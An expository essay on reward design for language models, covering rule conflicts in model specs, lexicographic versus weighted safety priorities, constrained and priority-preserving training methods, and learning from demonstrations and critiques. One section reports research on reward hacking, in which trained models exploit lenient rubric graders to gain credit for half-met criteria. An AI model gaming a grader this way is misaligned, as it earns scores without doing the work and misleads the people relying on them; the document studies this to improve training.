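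### Conflicts, gaps and lenient graders

A written rule can still conflict with other rules. For *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Sleight and colleagues generated more than 300,000 requests that set two reasonable values against each other. In one, a user wants a paragraph for a board meeting that promises, without caveats, that a move to cloud computing will cut costs by 50%. Twelve leading models of the time diverged substantially on over 70,000 of the requests.

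The researchers also checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published rules. All five broke the rules or came close on 9.7% of the requests where their responses differed greatly, compared with 0.7% of those where they responded similarly. If five different approaches all fail, the rules may leave no acceptable answer, although the models could also share a fault. The requests were meant to cause conflict, so these rates don't apply to ordinary use.

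The three AI models that graded compliance also disagreed with one another. Any two of them agreed about 70% of the time, and the three together scored 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Much of the disagreement came from different interpretations of the rules' wording, so a developer who switches graders may also change what a rule means in practice.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied how training exploits a grader's mistakes. They trained models on medical and scientific rubrics and had three stronger AI judges check each newly credited criterion. With a weak grader, the share of this new credit that all three judges rejected rose from 39% to 65% during medical training. With a strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common mistake, about a third of the total, was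 giving credit when a response met only one of a criterion's two required parts. This is a particular problem for conditional rules. If a developer writes "finds out who is asking and then gives the correct dose", a lenient grader may give full credit for the dose alone, even though the criterion includes the condition.

A better grader can't apply a criterion that isn't in the rubric. Even with the strong grader, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges who saw no rubric preferred the original. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics rewarded completeness and left out failures such as irrelevance. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* instead attributes the problem to adding up the scores for separate criteria. Its figures are consistent with both explanations, because grouping the criteria without changing them recovered only about a third of the lost score.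 The remaining loss could come partly from faults that no criterion mentions, such as burying urgent advice in a long answer.

Written rules also can't supply facts that the system doesn't have. OpenAI acknowledges that its models rarely have full information about a user's situation and can rely only on what appears in the conversation. Unless the developer has some way to check, a rule that nurses may have the dose therefore becomes, in practice, a rule that anyone who claims to be a nurse may have it.

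## Can one number express strict priorities?

An instruction such as "put safety first, then be as useful as you can" ranks two objectives but leaves open how the ranking works. Suppose a grader scores the three responses to the ibuprofen prompt from 0 to 1 for safety and from 0 to 10 for usefulness.

| Response | Safety | Usefulness | 50 × safety + usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: reassures, with an ulcer warning | 0.95 | 9 | 56.5 |
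| B: advises against the combination | 0.98 | 6 | 55.0 |
| C: declines to discuss medicines | 0.99 | 0 | 49.5 |

Taken strictly, the instruction describes a lexicographic priority, in which a lower objective counts only between options that tie on every higher one. Dictionaries order words the same way, since the second letter matters only when the first letters match. Under this rule C is the correct choice because it has the highest safety score, and its uselessness would count against it only if another response also scored exactly 0.99 for safety.

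The developer may instead have meant a threshold constraint, which selects the most useful response among those that reach some minimum safety. If the minimum is, say, 0.97, that response is B. Or the developer may have meant that safety deserves a large weight in a sum. With a weight of 50, A has the highest total.

The three rules differ in how much usefulness a little extra safety is worth. Under a strict priority, it is worth any amount. Under a constraint, it is worth any amount while safety is below the minimum, and nothing once the minimum is met. With a weight of 50, every 0.01 of safety is worth half a point of usefulness.

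### How large would the weight have to be?

A larger weight can make the sum behave like a strict priority. If safety scores come in steps of 0.01, any safety weight above 1,000 makes the smallest step worth more than the whole 10-point usefulness scale. With a weight of 1,001, a step is worth 10.01 points, and C comes first. One number can express a strict priority between responses if the developer knows the smallest possible difference in safety scores in advance.

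Suppose a finer grader gives response D a safety score of 0.981 and a usefulness score of 0, and response E a safety score of 0.980 and a usefulness score of 10. A strict priority on safety puts D first. But at a safety weight of 1,001, D's extra safety adds only about 1 point, so E wins by about 9. A weight above 10,000 would rank this pair correctly, but the same problem could return if two responses differed in safety by only 0.0001. For any weight w, a usefulness advantage of 10 outweighs a safety difference smaller than 10/w, so no finite weight works when safety differences can be arbitrarily small.

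No formula can express a strict priority of safety over usefulness as a single score if safety can take any value between 0 and 1. Each safety level would need its own range of scores, from the least useful response at that level to the most useful, and these ranges couldn't overlap. Each range would contain at least one fraction. All fractions can be listed one after another, so the ranges could be listed too. But the values between 0 and 1 can't all be listed, so there are more safety levels than separate ranges.

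Computers store numbers with finite precision, so in principle some weight on safety is always large enough to give it strict priority over usefulness. But a very large weight also magnifies errors. With a weight of 1,001, an error of 0.01 in the predicted safety score outweighs any difference in predicted usefulness.

Differences in safety also have no minimum size when developers compare policies instead of single responses. Even if every response is either safe or unsafe, two policies' rates of unsafe responses can differ by one in a thousand, or one in a billion. If an unsafe response lowers the reward by 1,001 points, one more of them per thousand prompts lowers the average reward by about 1 point. A policy that gives that extra unsafe response but gains 2 points of average usefulness gets the higher reward, although a strict priority on safety would reject it.

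### The axiom that strict priorities break

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out when one number is enough for choosing between uncertain prospects. They considered "lotteries", which are sets of outcomes with a probability for each. A policy is a lottery over responses. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, set out the four axioms:

- **Completeness:** given any two lotteries, a person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
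- **Transitivity:** someone who likes p at least as much as q, and q at least as much as r, likes p at least as much as r.
- **Independence:** someone who prefers q to r also prefers a coin toss between p and q to the same coin toss between p and r.
- **Continuity:** if p is at least as good as q, and q at least as good as r, some mix of p and r is exactly as good as q.

A person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if we can give each outcome a number, called its utility, so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher average utility. These numbers are unique except for the choice of unit and zero point.

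Strict priorities violate the last axiom, continuity. Suppose a model can give a helpful, safe answer, refuse, or give an answer that kills the user. Continuity requires that some gamble between the helpful answer and the deadly one be exactly as good as the refusal. Someone who puts safety strictly first prefers the refusal whenever the chance of death is above zero, and the helpful answer when it is exactly zero, so no such gamble exists.

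In 1954 the mathematician Melvin Hausner proved that preferences satisfying the other three axioms, with or without continuity, can be represented by giving each outcome a list of numbers. To compare two lotteries, a person averages each entry and prefers the lottery with the higher average in the first entry where they differ. If continuity also holds, one number is enough. So anyone whose preferences satisfy those three axioms but don't fit a single utility must have a strict priority somewhere. The theorem also allows a developer who ranks safety strictly above usefulness to add any multiple of the safety score to the usefulness score. This leaves the order unchanged because usefulness counts only between options with equal safety, but adding usefulness to the safety score would change it.

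Hausner's theorem doesn't determine how long the list is. Shakerinava and colleagues identify a case that needs exactly two numbers. They assume that one outcome is so bad that any chance of it makes a lottery worse than every lottery without it, and that continuity holds among all other outcomes. The first number is the chance of avoiding the terrible outcome, and the second reflects the benefit of the others. In their example, an agent gives up the richer of two routes when it is more dangerous, but takes it from a different starting point where both routes are equally dangerous.

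The result for strict priorities extends to decisions made over many steps, assuming that past events don't affect preferences about the future. Under a mild condition on how much later rewards count, some fixed policy is then best from every starting point, as with an ordinary reward. Threshold constraints lack this property because they violate independence as well as continuity. The best policy under a constraint may have to choose actions at random, and may depend on where the system is likely to start. Strict priorities are therefore closer to ordinary rewards than thresholds are, though neither can be expressed as one number.

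### What a single reward can't rank

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, ask which ways of combining several objectives a single reward can reproduce. They consider Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state and action. Each objective i has its own reward Rᵢ, and Jᵢ(π) is the average total that policy π collects on it, with later rewards counting for less. A single reward reproduces a rule for combining objectives if it ranks every pair of policies as the rule does. They prove that this is possible only if the rule amounts to a linear weighting:

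R(s, a) = w₁ · R₁(s, a) + … + wₖ · Rₖ(s, a)

A single reward can't express a worst-case objective, which ranks policies by the lower of their average scores. Suppose one policy scores 10 on safety and 0 on usefulness, and another scores 0 and 10. Tossing a coin to choose between them gives an average of 5 on each, so under the worst-case objective the coin toss ranks above both policies. But under any single reward, the coin toss's average reward is halfway between those of the two policies, so it can't beat both.

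The theorem has corollaries for the rules that matter here:

| Rule for ranking policies | When a single reward can reproduce it |
|---|---|
| Strict priority | Only if no two objectives really differ |
| Best worst-case average | Only if the same objective is always the lowest |
| Usefulness, once safety reaches a minimum | Only if all policies reach the minimum, none exceeds it, or both objectives rank policies identically |

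In the first row, two objectives "really differ" if each ranks some policies above others and their rankings are neither identical nor exactly reversed. Skalse and Abate compare their theorem to one that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. He showed that if a group's preferences follow a utility function, and the group is indifferent whenever all its members are, the group's utility must be a weighted sum of theirs.

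The result depends on requiring the reward to rank all policies correctly. If the reward only has to make one chosen policy the best, then any policy that always takes the same action in the same state is optimal under some reward. Defenders of the reward hypothesis, the idea that maximising one cumulative number can express any goal, could use this weaker standard. Skalse and Abate prefer the stronger one because training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward must also rank the imperfect policies that training does find.

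The theorem also concerns averages over a policy, not scores for individual responses. A developer can use the lower of a response's safety and usefulness scores as an ordinary scalar reward, but no single reward can rank policies by the lower of their average safety and average usefulness.

### Training with a constraint

Developers have kept safety and usefulness apart in training for several years. Meta's Llama 2, released in 2023, had one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. A method called Safe RLHF, from the same year, trained the policy to be helpful while keeping its average harm below a limit. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, describe a common form for such methods. With one safety constraint, it is:

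maximise the average of r_useful − β · KL(π ‖ π₀), subject to: average of r_safe ≥ c

To handle the constraint, the developer chooses a minimum average safety c, and training searches for a weight λ, called a multiplier, that meets it. At each step, the policy learns from a single reward, the linear weighting r_useful + λ · (r_safe − c), with the usual KL penalty. The multiplier rises when average safety is below c and falls when it is above, though never below zero.

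In the ibuprofen example, ignoring the KL penalty, A gets the highest reward when λ is below 100, and B when it is slightly above. At exactly 100 they tie. The best policy with an average safety of at least 0.97 gives A a third of the time and B two thirds of the time. It has an average safety of exactly 0.97 and an average usefulness of 7, compared with 6 for always giving B. But A's safety score is only 0.95, so a third of users get a response below 0.97 even though the policy meets the constraint on average.

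The tie also makes training unstable. When λ drifts below 100, the policy moves towards A, safety falls, λ rises past 100, and the policy moves back towards B. Li and colleagues explain that the standard methods are guaranteed to settle only if the developer averages over many training steps, but users get the model from the last step. Their own method predicts the next change in both the policy and λ to dampen the swings.

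The last policy provably converges to the best one if training can set the probability of each response freely. For a real neural network, the proof establishes only that the last policy ends up near the best one, at a distance that depends on estimation errors and on what the network can represent. Both results assume that some policy meets every constraint with room to spare.

### Training on ordered pairs

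The priority can also go into the comparisons. *SPA* (Huang, Wang and Zhang, 2026) does this without human annotators. A language model writes several responses to a prompt, scores each for harmlessness and helpfulness, then writes an improved response. The method keeps a prompt only if the improved response beats all the others on both scores and the scores don't vary too much. It then forms pairs in which the chosen response is more harmless, or equally harmless and more helpful, and trains the model on them.

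The researchers say that optimising harmlessness fully before helpfulness isn't feasible for a large neural network, so their method only approximates a strict order. The approximation is loosest where the objectives conflict. Training gives each pair the weight

weight = (|Δharmless + Δhelpful| / batch average)^α

where each Δ is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, and α is a positive constant. If the chosen response is one point more harmless and one point less helpful, the sum is zero and the pair has no influence on training. If it is one point better on both, the pair counts fully, although such a pair gives no evidence about which objective comes first.

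In the main test, GPT-4o scored answers from versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The weighted versions learned from pairs ranked by a weighted sum of harmlessness and helpfulness.

| Version | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 9.62 | 5.23 |
| Weighted 6 to 4 | 9.87 | 6.14 |
| Weighted 8 to 2 | 9.30 | 6.85 |
| Weighted 9 to 1 | 9.90 | 6.17 |
| SPA with a standard loss | 9.96 | 5.80 |
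| SPA | 9.90 | 7.14 |

SPA was as harmless as the best weighted version and clearly more helpful. But it also had the improved responses, the filtering and its own loss function, so the ordering of the pairs may explain little of the gain. The weighted versions were also erratic, since changing the weights from 6:4 to 8:2 made the model less harmless. On WildGuard, a set of prompts from outside the training data, SPA raised harmlessness from 8.22 to 9.29, while helpfulness fell from 6.11 to 5.26.

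### Stopping a secondary reward from taking over

Many current training methods sample a group of responses to the same prompt and compute each response's advantage, which is how far its reward is above or below the group's average, usually divided by the spread of the rewards. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (Yuan, Diao and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding the advantages for two objectives can reverse their priority.

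Suppose correctness is the primary objective and brevity the secondary one, and a model gives five answers to a maths problem. Two are correct but long, two are wrong and long, and one is wrong but short. Being short is rarer than being correct in this group, so it earns a larger advantage.

| Answer | Correctness | Brevity | Sum | Priority-preserving | After re-centring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
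| Correct, long (two) | 1.22 | −0.50 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 1.05 |
| Wrong, short | −0.82 | 2.00 | 1.18 | −0.01 | 0.23 |
| Wrong, long (two) | −0.82 | −0.50 | −1.32 | −1.32 | −1.17 |

Simply adding the advantages for correctness and brevity makes training encourage the wrong short answer more than the correct ones. A smaller weight on brevity makes such reversals rarer but can't rule them out, because the sizes of the advantages vary from group to group.

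Another remedy is gating, in which the secondary reward counts only if the response passes on the primary one. This protects the priority, but the model learns nothing from differences among the responses that fail. Yuan and colleagues propose a softer rule. When the two advantages have the same sign, they are added as before. When the signs differ, the combined advantage is

A = A₁ · (1 − tanh(α · |A₂| / |A₁|))

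where A₁ is the primary advantage, A₂ the secondary one, and α the weight of the secondary objective (1 in the table). The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 without reaching it, so a conflicting secondary objective can shrink the primary advantage almost to nothing but can't change its sign.

Training then recenters the combined advantages so that they average zero. This keeps the correct answers ahead, but it can make a slightly negative advantage positive, so training still makes the wrong short answer in the table somewhat more likely. The method guarantees only that responses scoring above average on the primary objective stay ahead of those scoring below average. If safety is the primary objective and two responses are both above average on it, the less safe one can still rank above the safer one by being more useful, so this isn't a full lexicographic priority either.

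The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to solve maths problems correctly and, as a secondary objective, to stay under 8,000 tokens (word fragments). Accuracy averaged 53.4% before training. It fell to 51.0% when they added the advantages together and rose to 59.9% with the new rule, which also kept more answers within the limit (87.6% against 81.2%). An existing method they chose to represent gating reached 50.9% accuracy.

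The average gives equal weight to tests of very different sizes. On one exam with only 30 questions, the new rule raised correct answers from 14 to 21, which accounts for nearly half of its average lead over addition. On a separate set of tool-use tasks, the lead was smaller, 89.9% against 87.7%. For models that handle images, the researchers also report better safety with strong helpfulness when they made safety the primary objective.

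### Orders that developers state in words

AI developers' published rules also contain priorities, but those mostly concern whose instructions prevail. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, organises the company's guidance around five values and calls for models to use judgment where instructions don't cover a situation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits that remain.

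This order works more like a series of constraints than a lexicographic priority. OpenAI asks the model to follow the user's wishes within the boundaries, not to satisfy the company as fully as possible before considering the user at all.

Microsoft's draft code of September 2026 contains a stronger ranking. It places human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, told Reuters that the code is a constitution of sorts for future models (*Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026). The 37-page document is meant to guide development from 2027, according to Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*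 (2026).

Little is public about how developers build such orders into training. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese report based on Reuters, OpenAI says that its models don't yet fully reflect the new rules and that it is exploring new training methods. Yuan and colleagues cite Microsoft's technical report on its model MAI-Thinking-1 as an example of gating. That suggests Microsoft has given one reward priority over another in training, but not that it has trained a model on the priorities in the draft code.

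A written order of priorities also needs examples in which the order changes the answer. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the new spec similar in substance to the old one and complains that many of its new examples have overdetermined answers, so they don't show what to do in difficult cases.

### When a trivial gain outweighs everything

The main objection to strict priorities is that they let a trivial gain in safety outweigh any benefit. In the ibuprofen example, declining to discuss medicines beats useful advice because it scores 0.01 higher on safety. When scores are precise, ties hardly ever occur, so usefulness hardly ever counts. The same problem arises when an outcome is treated as so bad that no gain can offset it. Almost any action carries some tiny chance of disaster, and a system that always compared those chances first would ignore nearly everything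 else. People don't usually make decisions this way. For example, they drive to the shops despite a small chance of a fatal crash.

The results for SPA give a small example. The version with a standard loss scored slightly higher than the full method on harmlessness (9.96 against 9.90) but much lower on helpfulness (5.80 against 7.14). If harmlessness had strict priority, the standard loss would be the better choice. Huang and colleagues favor the full method for its better trade-off, and most developers would probably do the same.

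Defenders can reply that a priority should apply only up to an acceptable level. Huang and colleagues, for example, aim to meet a safety threshold before improving helpfulness. One number can express this rule for individual responses. The reward can equal a response's usefulness if its safety score is at least 0.97, and otherwise its safety score minus 1, which is always negative. But a response with a safety score of 0.969 and a usefulness of 10 would lose to a useless one with a safety score of 0.970. Because training maximises the average reward, the resulting model may also still give an occasional unsafe response in exchange for more usefulness elsewhere.

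A gentler version of strict priority allows some slack, so that small differences on the higher objective count as ties. Shakerinava and colleagues mention a 2015 algorithm by Wray and colleagues that gives each objective some slack. The amount can change the result. B wins if safety may fall 0.02 below the best available score, but A wins if it may fall 0.05 below. Choosing the slack therefore means deciding how much safety to give up for usefulness, which is the decision a strict priority was supposed to avoid.

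Slack, which treats small differences as ties, can make even one person's preferences circular. Suppose a developer puts safety before usefulness, compares responses two at a time, and treats safety differences of up to 0.035 as ties. A beats B and B beats C, because each pair ties on safety and the winner is more useful. But C beats A, because C's safety score is 0.04 higher. No single reward can reproduce these preferences, since it would have to score A above B, B above C, and C above A.

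Measuring the slack from the safest available response removes the circle, but the choice then depends on which other responses are available. With all three responses, only B and C are safe enough, so B wins. Without C, B is the safest response and A is close enough to it to qualify, so A wins.

Shakerinava and colleagues accept that objectives that can't be traded off at all may be less common in practice. One possible example they give is keeping an AI system inside a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what it can affect. If each action either stays inside the sandbox or doesn't, many actions tie on this primary objective and can then be ranked by usefulness.

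## What do demonstrations and critiques say that a score leaves out?

Suppose three annotators compare the first two responses to the ibuprofen prompt. All three choose B, which advises against taking the drug with wine, over A, which reassures most healthy adults. Each also writes down what is wrong with A.

| Critique of A | Repair it calls for | Why she chose B |
|---|---|---|
| The reassurance is wrong for people who take ibuprofen every day | Limit the claim to an occasional dose | B doesn't make the claim |
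| The ulcer warning comes last, where a hurried reader will miss it | Move the warning to the top | B warns everyone in its first sentence |
| It doesn't ask what other medicines the user takes | Ask before answering | B sends the user to a pharmacist, who will ask |

The file records "B over A" three times, so the policy learns to answer more like B, although none of the three people asked for a blanket warning. They might all prefer A with the three repairs over both original responses, but nobody has compared that version with anything.

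A comparison between two responses carries at most one bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If we expect nine out of ten annotators to choose the same response, one more comparison carries about half a bit on average.

A demonstration can convey far more information, because an annotator who writes her own response picks it from a vast number of possible texts. Her response might include all three repairs. But if she opens with the ulcer warning and writes in short sentences, the policy will learn to imitate both, even if only the warning mattered to her.

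A critique can describe a fault in a response, where it occurs, why it matters and how to fix it, while a score may not even show what kind of fault it is. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which one critique calls a response redundant but correct, and another calls a response compact but full of typos. Both critiques could be converted to a reward of 0.8, though the first response needs cutting and the second needs proofreading.

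### Every kind of feedback as a choice

A developer could build a separate learning method for each kind of feedback. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, instead treat every kind as a choice from a set of options, and so as evidence about one underlying reward. To use a choice, the learner needs to know the options and what behaviour each option stands for, which they call its grounding. The chance that a person picks option c is then

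P(c) = exp(η · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(η · r(ψ(c′)))

where ψ(c) is the behaviour that c stands for, r is the reward of that behaviour, and the sum runs over all the options c′. As in the analysis of distortion, η measures how reliably the person picks the better option. With two responses as the options and η at 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. For a demonstration, the options are everything the person could have done.

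The account also covers behaviour that nobody intends as feedback. Someone who switches off a robot could have let it continue, so the learner can infer that standing still was better than what the robot was about to do. If a house has an untrodden carpet beside a paved path, the people who live there have probably been avoiding the carpet, and a robot should too.

It can even correct an overly literal reading. A robot that stands still obeys the instruction "Do not go into the water". But someone who wanted the robot to stand still could have said so, so their choice of different words is evidence that they wanted something else.

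Because every kind of feedback is evidence about the same reward, a learner can combine them by multiplying their likelihoods. If a demonstration is twice as likely under one candidate reward as under another, and a comparison is three times as likely, together they favor the first candidate by six to one. The learner can also work out which kind of feedback would be most informative and ask for it. A person's choice between kinds of feedback is evidence too, since someone who switches a robot off instead of nudging it probably thinks its plan was too flawed to fix with a small correction.

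Interpreting this feedback correctly depends on knowing which options the person had. If an annotator leaves a warning about blood thinners out of her demonstration because she has never heard of the risk, a learner that assumes she could have written anything will infer that she doesn't want the warning. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) finds that some mistakes of this kind are very harmful, while others do no harm on average.

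Multiplying also assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent, given the reward. If an annotator chooses B and then writes a critique to justify her choice, the critique adds less evidence than an independent judgment would. And the account assumes a single reward, so if a nurse and a recovering alcoholic want different answers, it can treat their disagreement only as error. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that combining the wishes of several people remains an open problem.

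The account also leaves out reasons. Grounding turns a critique into the set of responses that satisfy it, so "move the ulcer warning to the top" becomes the set of all responses that open with the warning. This set captures the requested change but not the reason for it, which is that hurried readers miss late warnings. That reason would apply equally to questions about other drugs. The learner still ends up with a scalar reward, so richer feedback can make that reward more accurate but can't restore anything that one number can't express.

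### When comparisons narrow a reward down further

Feedback that looks richer isn't always more informative. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that unlimited comparisons narrow down a reward more than unlimited demonstrations, corrections or emergency stops.

Suppose an annotator ranks ten possible responses without ties and never makes a mistake. There are about 3.6 million possible rankings. Demonstrating her favorite response leaves a tenth of them possible, while a single comparison leaves half. But a second demonstration adds nothing, because she will give the same response again. Further comparisons keep ruling out rankings until only one is left.

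The proof concerns agents that move through an environment, but the logic is similar. If the teacher makes no errors, every kind of feedback reduces to claims that one path is at least as good as another. A demonstration implies that the demonstrated path is at least as good as any other from the same starting point. A correction implies that the corrected path is at least as good as the original, and an emergency stop implies that halting is at least as good as carrying on. Comparisons can establish all these claims, and can also rank two bad paths or two paths with different starting points.

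The theorem assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, that the teacher can compare any two paths, and that the other kinds of feedback don't already imply every ranking. It also assumes that the teacher makes no errors, and this assumption matters most. Under the formula above with a moderate η, the annotator would sometimes demonstrate her second choice, and more often than her third, so enough demonstrations would reveal her whole ranking. The theorem doesn't cover written critiques, which are not among the four kinds of feedback.

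The ranking of feedback types changes when feedback is limited. In a small grid world with two features, Larian and colleagues measured what share of the candidate rewards remained possible after 1 to 20 pieces of feedback. Demonstrations always left the smallest share, because each one covers many decisions, and comparisons came close only after about 15. Jeon and colleagues had found a similar pattern in their own grid worlds, where it was better to request demonstrations early on and comparisons later, for fine-tuning. Neither study accounts for the person's effort, though, and writing a good answer takes much longer than choosing between two.

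The choice of comparisons also matters. In another set of grids, which contained lava, emergency stops were better than randomly chosen comparisons for learning the reward. The stops came just before the agent entered the lava, while two random paths rarely differed in whether they touched it. Chatbot candidates that share the same values pose a similar problem.

### Training on six kinds of feedback

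Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, tested whether other kinds of feedback could replace or supplement comparisons. They used ten simulated environments: six tasks in which a body learns to move, one robot arm task and three driving tasks. A program generated the feedback from the true reward and from expert agents.

The six kinds were ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions, and comparisons between descriptions. The program produced descriptions by grouping similar situations and actions and giving each group a number, its average true reward, as if a person had said how good things like this usually are. For each kind of feedback, the researchers generated 10,000 items, trained a reward model, and then trained an agent on its rewards. They repeated this with five sets of data.

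Every kind of feedback worked in some environments, and comparisons had no general advantage. The two kinds of description usually produced the best agents, but demonstrations worked best for training a simulated swimmer. When the researchers added errors to the feedback, the rewards learned from descriptions stayed closer to the true reward than those learned from ratings or comparisons.

That result probably overstates how well descriptions would work in practice, because no person could supply 10,000 accurate averages. Each description also applied to a single step, so the reward model didn't have to work out which step deserved the credit, as it did with the other kinds of feedback, which covered up to 50 steps at a time.

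Reward models that closely matched the true reward didn't reliably produce better agents. In the humanoid environment, agents came close to expert performance with rewards that matched the true one poorly, particularly those learned from demonstrations. How much feedback narrows down the reward, which Larian and colleagues measured in their grid, is therefore only a rough guide to how useful that feedback will be in training.

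Metz and colleagues combined the six kinds of feedback by averaging the predictions of the six reward models, and also tried giving more weight to the predictions that seemed more certain. The combination matched the best single kind of feedback in one running task, but in a walking task it did no better than the average single kind, and sometimes worse. Preliminary tests suggested that combining only some of the kinds works better than combining all six.

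### Learning from critiques without turning them into scores

Language models can read a critique and learn from it without anyone first converting it into a number. A fair test of whether this helps more than a score takes both kinds of feedback from the same source. Luo and colleagues did this by having GPT-5-nano write critiques of each answer from a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and also score it.

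Their method trains the model on a critique, followed by the question and the answer that received the critique, so the model learns which kinds of answer receive which kinds of critique. To get a good answer later, the developer supplies a favorable critique and the model writes an answer to match. In a second stage, the model writes answers this way, GPT-5-nano writes new critiques of them, and the model trains on the new pairs. The main comparison was with GRPO, a standard method that trains on how each answer's reward compares with the average for a group of answers to the same question.

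| Tests | Before training | Best result with scores | Critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, average of five | 27.0% | 38.4% | 38.7% |
| General reasoning, average of three | 38.7% | 47.5% | 47.8% |

The model learned about as well from critiques as from scores, so the extra detail brought no clear gain. One likely reason is that these questions have right answers, so a score that tracks correctness preserves most of what matters. In the first stage, the researchers also dropped questions on which the model's answers were all right or all wrong. Critiques should help most on the all-wrong questions, because identical scores give GRPO no training signal.

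Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use feedback to find where an answer went wrong. The model writes an answer, receives feedback such as an error message, and then reassesses each token of the answer with the feedback in view. The advantage of each token is

log (probability after reading the feedback / probability before)

If the feedback cuts a token's probability from 90% to 10%, the token's advantage is about −2.2, and training makes it less likely. Tokens whose probabilities don't change get an advantage of zero, whereas GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. In one example, the model wrote a function that returned the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback was "Don't include n." Reassessing the answer with that feedback singled out the few tokens responsible for the mistake.

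On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, Qwen3-8B reached 48.8% with this method and 41.2% with GRPO. The method matched GRPO's final result with a quarter as many attempts. The gain doesn't come only from the written feedback. On science and tool-use tasks with no written feedback, Hübotter and colleagues instead showed the model one of its own successful attempts, which works like a demonstration. This scored 70.2% overall, compared with 66.6% for GRPO, although GRPO did better in biology.

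*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gains. In it, Llama-3.1-8B answers a question, receives a critique from a much larger model and tries again. One version of the method trains the model to give the improved answer on the first attempt. The other uses ordinary reward training but also trains the model to predict the critique. The table shows how good the first answers were after training, with no critique available.

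| Task | Before training | GRPO, rewards only | Learning from revisions | Predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500 (competition maths) | 37.6% | 55.8% | 59.8% | 63.6% |
| LitBench (stories, out of 10) | 4.2 | 6.8 | 8.8 | 8.4 |

The critiques helped most on the puzzles, where the untrained model's success rate was only 5.8%. Reward-only training therefore gives the model few successes to learn from, while a critique can make even a failure useful. Song and colleagues give another explanation, that the puzzles used for training and testing were more alike than the maths problems were.

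When the model read critiques and revised its answers during training, but learned only from the rewards, its first answers usually did not improve. On the logic puzzles, those first answers were 35.2% accurate, against 37.3% with plain GRPO. One large exception was a puzzle called Binary Matrix, where this approach raised accuracy from 12.5% to 95.0%.

The researchers tested whether the content of the critiques mattered by replacing each one with a sentence that gave only the verdict, correct or incorrect. Learning from revisions worked less well on logic puzzles and maths after this change, which is good evidence that the words carried useful information beyond the verdict. But the critic had about 30 times as many parameters as the model it taught, so some of that information was probably the larger model's knowledge of how to solve the problems. A human annotator's note on tone or emphasis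 might not help as much.

Training can also combine critiques with scores. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) trains a model on its first answers and on revisions guided by critiques, and reports better results than score-only methods across eight reasoning tasks.

### Vague critiques and literal readings

Critiques from real users are often vague. Luo and colleagues imitated this by having GPT-5-nano write some critiques in the style of a casual user and others in the style of a professional reviewer. A typical casual critique was that the logic seemed doubtful but the final number looked right. Under the same settings, training on the casual critiques gave an average of 32.8% on the maths tests, and training on the professional ones gave 35.3%. The untrained model scored 27.0%, so even the vague critiques were useful.

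Training a model only to write critiques, a method called critique fine-tuning, reduced the maths average from 27.0% to 9.1% with the same brief feedback. Luo and colleagues say the method can work with detailed, high-quality critiques. Song and colleagues also trained their model to predict critiques, but they combined this with reward training, which kept pushing the model to solve the problems.

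A model can also follow the wording of a critique and miss its point. Favorable critiques often praise an answer for being concise. When Luo and colleagues asked for answers that would earn such praise, the model's answers got shorter and training became unstable. Short answers probably earned praise for concision, which taught the model to write even shorter ones. The reviewer presumably meant that the answer had no unnecessary steps, but the model learned to leave out necessary ones. Removing critiques that mentioned length stopped the answers from getting shorter.

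Critiques can also be wrong, and training a critic on a score can fail to prevent this. *Critique-RL* (2025) describes critics whose reward depended on the answers another model gave before and after reading their critiques. These critics became either too cautious or too aggressive, and didn't get much better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The paper suggests this happened because the reward measured whether a critique helped the other model, but not whether the critic had judged the original answer correctly.

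## What uncertainty does one score hide, and can a reward model report it?

An annotator who writes a critique can add that she isn't sure or that other people would disagree with her, but a scalar reward can't record either.

Suppose the reward model gives three more responses to the ibuprofen prompt 5 out of 10. The first is plain, and every annotator would give it a 5. The second is jokey, and half the annotators would give it a 10 while the other half would give it a 0. The third is a poem. No annotator has judged a poem before, so the model's 5 is little more than a guess.

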